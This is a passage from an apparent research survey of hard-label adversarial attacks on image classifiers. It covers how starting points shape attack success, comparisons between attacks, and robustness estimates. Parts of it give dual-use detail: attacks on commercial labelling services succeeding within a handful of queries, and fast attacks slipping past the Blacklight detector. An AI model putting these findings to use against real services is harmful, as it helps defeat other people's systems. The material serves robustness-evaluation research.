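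The lack of an untargeted gain on ImageNet may also be weak evidence about how much starting points matter. If all 50 noisy candidates failed on most images, both attacks usually began from the direction of all +1s. GuidedRay would then have wasted 50 queries on each of those images, which fits its slight deficit at 500 queries. A better test would compare the all-+1s start with a stronger alternative.

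### Whether untargeted attacks can ignore the start

These results don't establish that the start hardly matters in untargeted attacks, because much of the evidence comes from experiments that did not look for an effect. Reza and colleagues tried their K = 50 start only on targeted attacks, and when attack papers report results at thousands of queries, an early advantage may already have disappeared.

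With budgets below 100 queries, DPAttack's frequency-based starts clearly help untargeted attacks. An ablation in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* shows how long the advantage lasts. It kept DPAttack's search and replaced its usual choice of start with coloured squares alone. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, success changed as follows:

| Queries | Usual start | Coloured squares only |
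|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.0% |

The worse start lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points at 200 queries and by 1 point at 2,000. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a success rate can't rise above 100%. Two attacks can also both get below the threshold with perturbations of different sizes, and the success rates would not show that difference.

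When queries cost money, an attack may end in its early phase. The same paper tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services. At an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1, the version with a fixed block size succeeded on 94% to 100% of images, with median query counts of 4 to 14 across the services. ADBA succeeded on 56% to 99%, with medians of 24 to 41. DPAttack also uses a different search, but an attack that ends after a handful of queries has had little time to use it. An untargeted attacker on such a service would gain more from a better start than from faster refinement after 1,000 queries.

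Even with enough queries to converge, the starting point can decide which minimum an untargeted attack reaches. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, apparently without a target, and the runs ended in two different minima at similar distances. The three-class example was similar, except that its second minimum was twice as far away as the first. Xiao and colleagues' 400 Sign-OPT runs on one MNIST image also ended at fairly similar distances, within 14% of the best. If the nearest few wrong classes usually lie at similar distances, an untargeted attack that misses the nearest one will still find an adversarial example almost as close.

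Vo and colleagues found larger differences between starting images in targeted attacks, but mainly in cases they had selected because an attack had failed. Their experiments and those of Xiao and colleagues used different datasets, so they can't establish how much of the contrast comes from whether the attack is targeted. The evidence that targeted attacks depend more on their starting image is suggestive for large query budgets and much stronger at a few thousand queries, because a targeted attack still has so much distance to remove at that point.

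### An experiment that would separate the start from the goal

A controlled comparison would use the same model, perturbation limit and refinement method, and vary the start and the goal independently. CGBA-H could serve as the refinement method because it works for both targeted and untargeted attacks. For each source image, the experimenter would run it twice from each of several starts, accepting only the target label in one run and any wrong label in the other.

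An image of the target class is a valid start for either attack, although the untargeted attack may cross a boundary earlier on the way to the source. To give both attacks the same first point, the experimenter could start the untargeted attack at the targeted boundary point and skip its initial binary search. A second pair of runs with the usual search would show how much of the untargeted advantage comes from the earlier crossing.

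A noisy image can also start both attacks if the experimenter chooses the target afterwards, using whatever wrong label the classifier gives the image. The attacks then differ only in whether refinement may move into other classes. Targets chosen this way could be unusually easy to reach, so the experiment would also need random target classes with reference images as starting points.

The main result would be how much the final perturbation varies between starts for each source image and goal, measured as a ratio at budgets from 50 to 20,000 queries. Ratios allow a fair comparison between an untargeted perturbation of 0.6 and a targeted one of 4. Success rates at the common limit would be a useful second measure, but one limit is likely to be too easy for one goal or too hard for the other. With 200 source images, ten starts, two goals and 20,000 queries per run, the experiment would take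 80 million queries, which is practical on a local model but not on a paid service.

If the spread across starting points shrinks towards zero for both targeted and untargeted attacks as the query budget grows, a better start only saves queries, and it saves more in targeted attacks because they have farther to go. If the targeted runs still differ widely after they stop improving, the cause is local minima in the target region. As the linear example shows, the untargeted runs could instead vary more than the targeted ones, because different starts can lead to different wrong classes.

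## How the starting point affects attack comparisons and robustness estimates

When two attacks begin from different starting points, the gap between their results reflects both the starting points and the refinement. Figures from Reza and colleagues show how large the effect of the starting point can be. One of their measures is the area under the curve of median perturbation against queries, up to 20,000 queries, where a smaller area means faster progress. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, all from random starts, the area is 341,965 for CGBA-H, 520,616 for HopSkipJump and 558,611 for CGBA, the worst of the five attacks tested.

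Suppose only CGBA had started from the best of 50 target-class directions. It would have reached a perturbation of 55 after about 130 queries instead of 3,500. If it then continued at its usual rate, its area would be about 340,000, about the same as CGBA-H's, and readers might attribute the improvement to its refinement method. Giving CGBA-H the same start would reduce its area to about 285,000 and restore its lead.

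Comparing attacks by area adds to the problem, because a good start improves the area much more than it improves the final perturbation. The first 3,500 queries are less than a fifth of the budget but account for 44% of CGBA's area.

### Giving every method the same start

Reza and colleagues used the same random start for every method in their main comparison. Liu and colleagues, who introduced qFool, kept their pairs of source and target images fixed. *GuidedRay* gives the same reference image to every attack except RayS, which doesn't use one, and leaves out attacks that need a surrogate model because the other attacks don't have one.

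Attacks given the same reference image can still start from different boundary points. A binary search and a coarse search along the straight line to that image can find different crossings of the boundary, and an attack that uses sign directions doesn't follow that line. To compare refinement alone, an experimenter would have to give every method the same boundary point and add the same number of queries to each method's total for finding it.

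Even when two attacks share a kind of starting point, the result of comparing them may hold only for that kind. In the ablation on a vision transformer in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, DPAttack's search beat ADBA's by 18 percentage points when both started from Gaussian noise, but lost by half a point when both started from a random image. Both comparisons are fair, but running only one would give a misleading picture of the two searches. Testing each search from several starts takes more work but shows where an advantage applies.

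When the goal is to choose an attack to use, it makes sense to run each one with its own recommended start. The result then reflects the starting point and the refinement together, so it shouldn't be credited to the refinement alone.

### One attack with two starts

The same paper runs Bounce, a published attack, with two kinds of start, which is rarely done. Bounce estimates the boundary's normal from random samples, as HopSkipJump does. The paper calls the starts "random" and "targeted" but does not define either term in its account of the experiments. All the attacks are untargeted, so "targeted" probably means starting from an image of another class instead of noise.

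These are the success rates on 200 images per model, with an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.05:

| Model and queries | HopSkipJump | Bounce, "random" | Bounce, "targeted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), 50 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), 500 | 20.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), 5,000 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), 500 | 44.0% | 43.0% | 29.5% |
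| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), 2,000 | 48.5% | 48.0% | 37.0% |

At 50 queries, changing the start made more difference than changing the attack. With the "random" start, Bounce matched HopSkipJump exactly on both models. With the "targeted" start, Bounce beat HopSkipJump by 11 points on ImageNet but lost to it by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same order as the VGG-16.

The early lead on ResNet-50 seems to come from a small group of very fragile images. With the "targeted" start, 9.5% of attacks succeeded within 10 queries, using 6 on average. Five halvings reduce an ℓ∞ distance of 1 to below 0.05, so these attacks probably succeeded during the first binary search, before any refinement.

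By 5,000 queries, the gap on ResNet-50 had shrunk to 3.5 points, or 7 images out of 200, which is within the noise. The "targeted" figure falls from 25.5% at 500 queries to 22.5% at 5,000. A single run can't lose successes by continuing, so the figures must come from separate runs, perhaps with different settings. The paper did tune the batch sizes of HopSkipJump and Bounce, because their default of 100 samples per estimate gave no successes on budgets below 100 queries. On CIFAR-10 the gap was still 11 points at 2,000 queries, so the choice of start mattered there well beyond the first few queries.

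### Counting the queries

The query budget should also cover failed attempts to find a start, as it does in *GuidedRay*. Leaving out the queries used for the start matters more when the budget is small. For example, DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose its block size on a standard model, which is 30% of a 50-query budget and 0.3% of a 5,000-query one.

Some of these queries can be shared between images. The DPAttack paper suggests choosing the block size on a few images and then reusing the most frequent choice. If the attacker uses 15 queries on each of ten images and then attacks 200 images, this adds less than one query per image. Someone attacking a single image can't share the queries this way. Evaluators should therefore report how many images share them.

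Many papers average queries over successful attacks only, which can make a more successful attack look slower. Suppose a test set has five easy images that take 100 queries each and five hard ones that take 2,000 each. An attack that solves only the easy images averages 100 queries. An attack that solves all ten averages 1,050, even though it is just as fast on the easy ones.

On the vision transformer with a budget of 5,000 queries, Bounce with the "targeted" start averaged 158 queries per successful attack, and DPAttack averaged 305. But Bounce succeeded on 17.0% of the images and DPAttack on 99.5%. If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, the averages become about 4,180 for Bounce and 330 for DPAttack.

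The same correction changes the ranking of two attacks in *GuidedRay*'s targeted tests on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures as 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | 3,702 |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 2,568 | 3,310 |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | 2,269 |

RayS looks much faster than Bounce only when the average excludes failed attacks. RayS attacks often fail because their start finds no direction that reaches the target class.

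*GuidedRay* also reports the average height of the success-rate curve between 0 and 5,000 queries, which contains the same information as the last column. If A is the average with failures counted as 5,000, this height is

1 − A/5,000.

For Bounce that gives 1 − 3,310/5,000 = 0.338, and for GuidedRay 0.546, both matching the published values. The paper also measures how many queries an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate. GuidedRay reaches 20% after 640 queries, and the next fastest attack, RayS, after 1,329. GuidedRay reaches 30% after 951 queries, but the next fastest is then Bounce, after 2,133, so the order of the slower attacks depends on the level chosen. Both measures include the failures.

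### How a poor start makes a model look robust

A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists within the threshold, but a failed attack may have missed one. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are vulnerable, and a poor starting point lowers that bound. Researchers who treat failures as evidence of robustness overestimate how robust the model is.

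In an extreme example, RayS had a 0% targeted success rate on ImageNet, while GuidedRay with 30 reference images succeeded on 77.4% of images against the same undefended classifier. The RayS result alone would suggest that the classifier was perfectly robust to targeted attacks.

The start can also change how much a defence appears to help. In the DPAttack paper's ablation with ADBA's search, attacks from Gaussian noise succeeded 3.2 times as often on the undefended vision transformer as on the adversarially trained WideResNet. From all +1s, they succeeded only 1.7 times as often. (The two models also differ in architecture, so neither ratio measures the effect of adversarial training alone.)

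The starting point also affects how well attack detectors perform in tests. Blacklight flags a sender after detecting enough very similar queries. In the DPAttack paper's test, it caught every Bounce attack with the "random" start but only 95% of those with the "targeted" start. The other 5% succeeded after an average of five queries, before Blacklight flagged them. Testing a detector only with starts that lead to slower attacks can therefore overestimate its effectiveness.

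### Adversarially trained models

*GuidedRay* tests targeted attacks on two defended CIFAR-10 models. One has ordinary adversarial training and the other uses TRADES, a variant that gives up some accuracy on normal images in exchange for robustness. Each test covers 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.03. These are the success rates:

| Attack | Adversarial training, 500 queries | Adversarial training, 5,000 | TRADES, 500 | TRADES, 5,000 |
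|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Tangent Attack | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Bounce | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 1.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 5.7% |

The older attacks, HopSkipJump and Bounce, stopped making progress well before they had found all the vulnerable images. Ten times as many queries gained them at most 0.3 points, while GuidedRay found adversarial inputs for more than four times as many images. Without the GuidedRay result, the small gain could easily have been taken as a sign that the robustness estimate had converged.

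The estimate rises but stays low. GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images at the same threshold on the undefended model, so the defended models are still far more robust. The size of the benefit is less certain because it depends on the attack. Bounce succeeds 53 times as often on the undefended model as on the adversarially trained one, while GuidedRay succeeds only 14 times as often. GuidedRay's success rate on the adversarially trained model was also still rising, from 4.8% at 3,000 queries to 5.7% at 5,000, so 5.7% is not an upper limit for this attack, and it does not apply to untargeted attacks.

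How much of the gain comes from the start is unclear, because GuidedRay also uses a different refinement method from the four older attacks, and the test on defended models leaves out RayS, which shares that method. Untargeted results from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* suggest that searching over sign directions accounts for part of the gain. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 queries and a threshold of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of images from its plain all-+1s start, compared with 4.5% for HopSkipJump and 3.5% for Bounce from either start. Running GuidedRay's screening with a different refinement method on the defended models would help show how much the start contributes.

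Reza and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 image pairs for targeted ones. CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the older untargeted attacks. The researchers suggest this is because adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which suits attacks guided by the boundary's normal vector.

### What an evaluation should report

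An evaluation should first report whether the starting point came from noise (and from which distribution), a fixed direction, a reference image, a surrogate or an earlier attack. Users can overlook this choice because libraries such as Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox apply a default if no start is set. The evaluation should name the library version and the start used, and save the starting inputs so that others can rerun the comparison. It should also give the perturbation size at the start, because a pasted patch can meet a loose threshold before any refinement.

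Papers should also list the queries spent on finding the starting point separately and include them in the total. They should report how many attacks never found a valid start and count those as failures. Success rates at several query budgets, including small ones, show whether an attack's advantage comes only from its starting point.

For targeted attacks, every success rate should be reported with the number of reference images the attacker had and how the attacker obtained and chose them. An attacker with 30 images has much more information than an attacker with one, even if both submit the same number of queries. The fairest test gives every attack the same reference images and lets each use them in its own way.

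Finally, an evaluation should repeat the attack from several starts for each source image and report the spread of results. A single success rate can't show whether the start matters. A 50% rate could mean that the attack always succeeds on half the images and never on the rest, or that it succeeds on every image half the time, depending on the start. With five independent starts per image, the attack would succeed at least once on 50% of images in the first case and 97% in the second (1 − 0.5⁵). A single-start test would give both models the same score, even though the second is vulnerable on almost every image.

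The equivalent for perturbation sizes is the range for each image, such as the 14% that Xiao and colleagues found on one MNIST digit. If repeating every attack takes too many queries, a random subset of images is enough. At 5,000 queries per run, attacking 100 images from five starts each takes 2.5 million queries, half as many as attacking 1,000 images from one start each.
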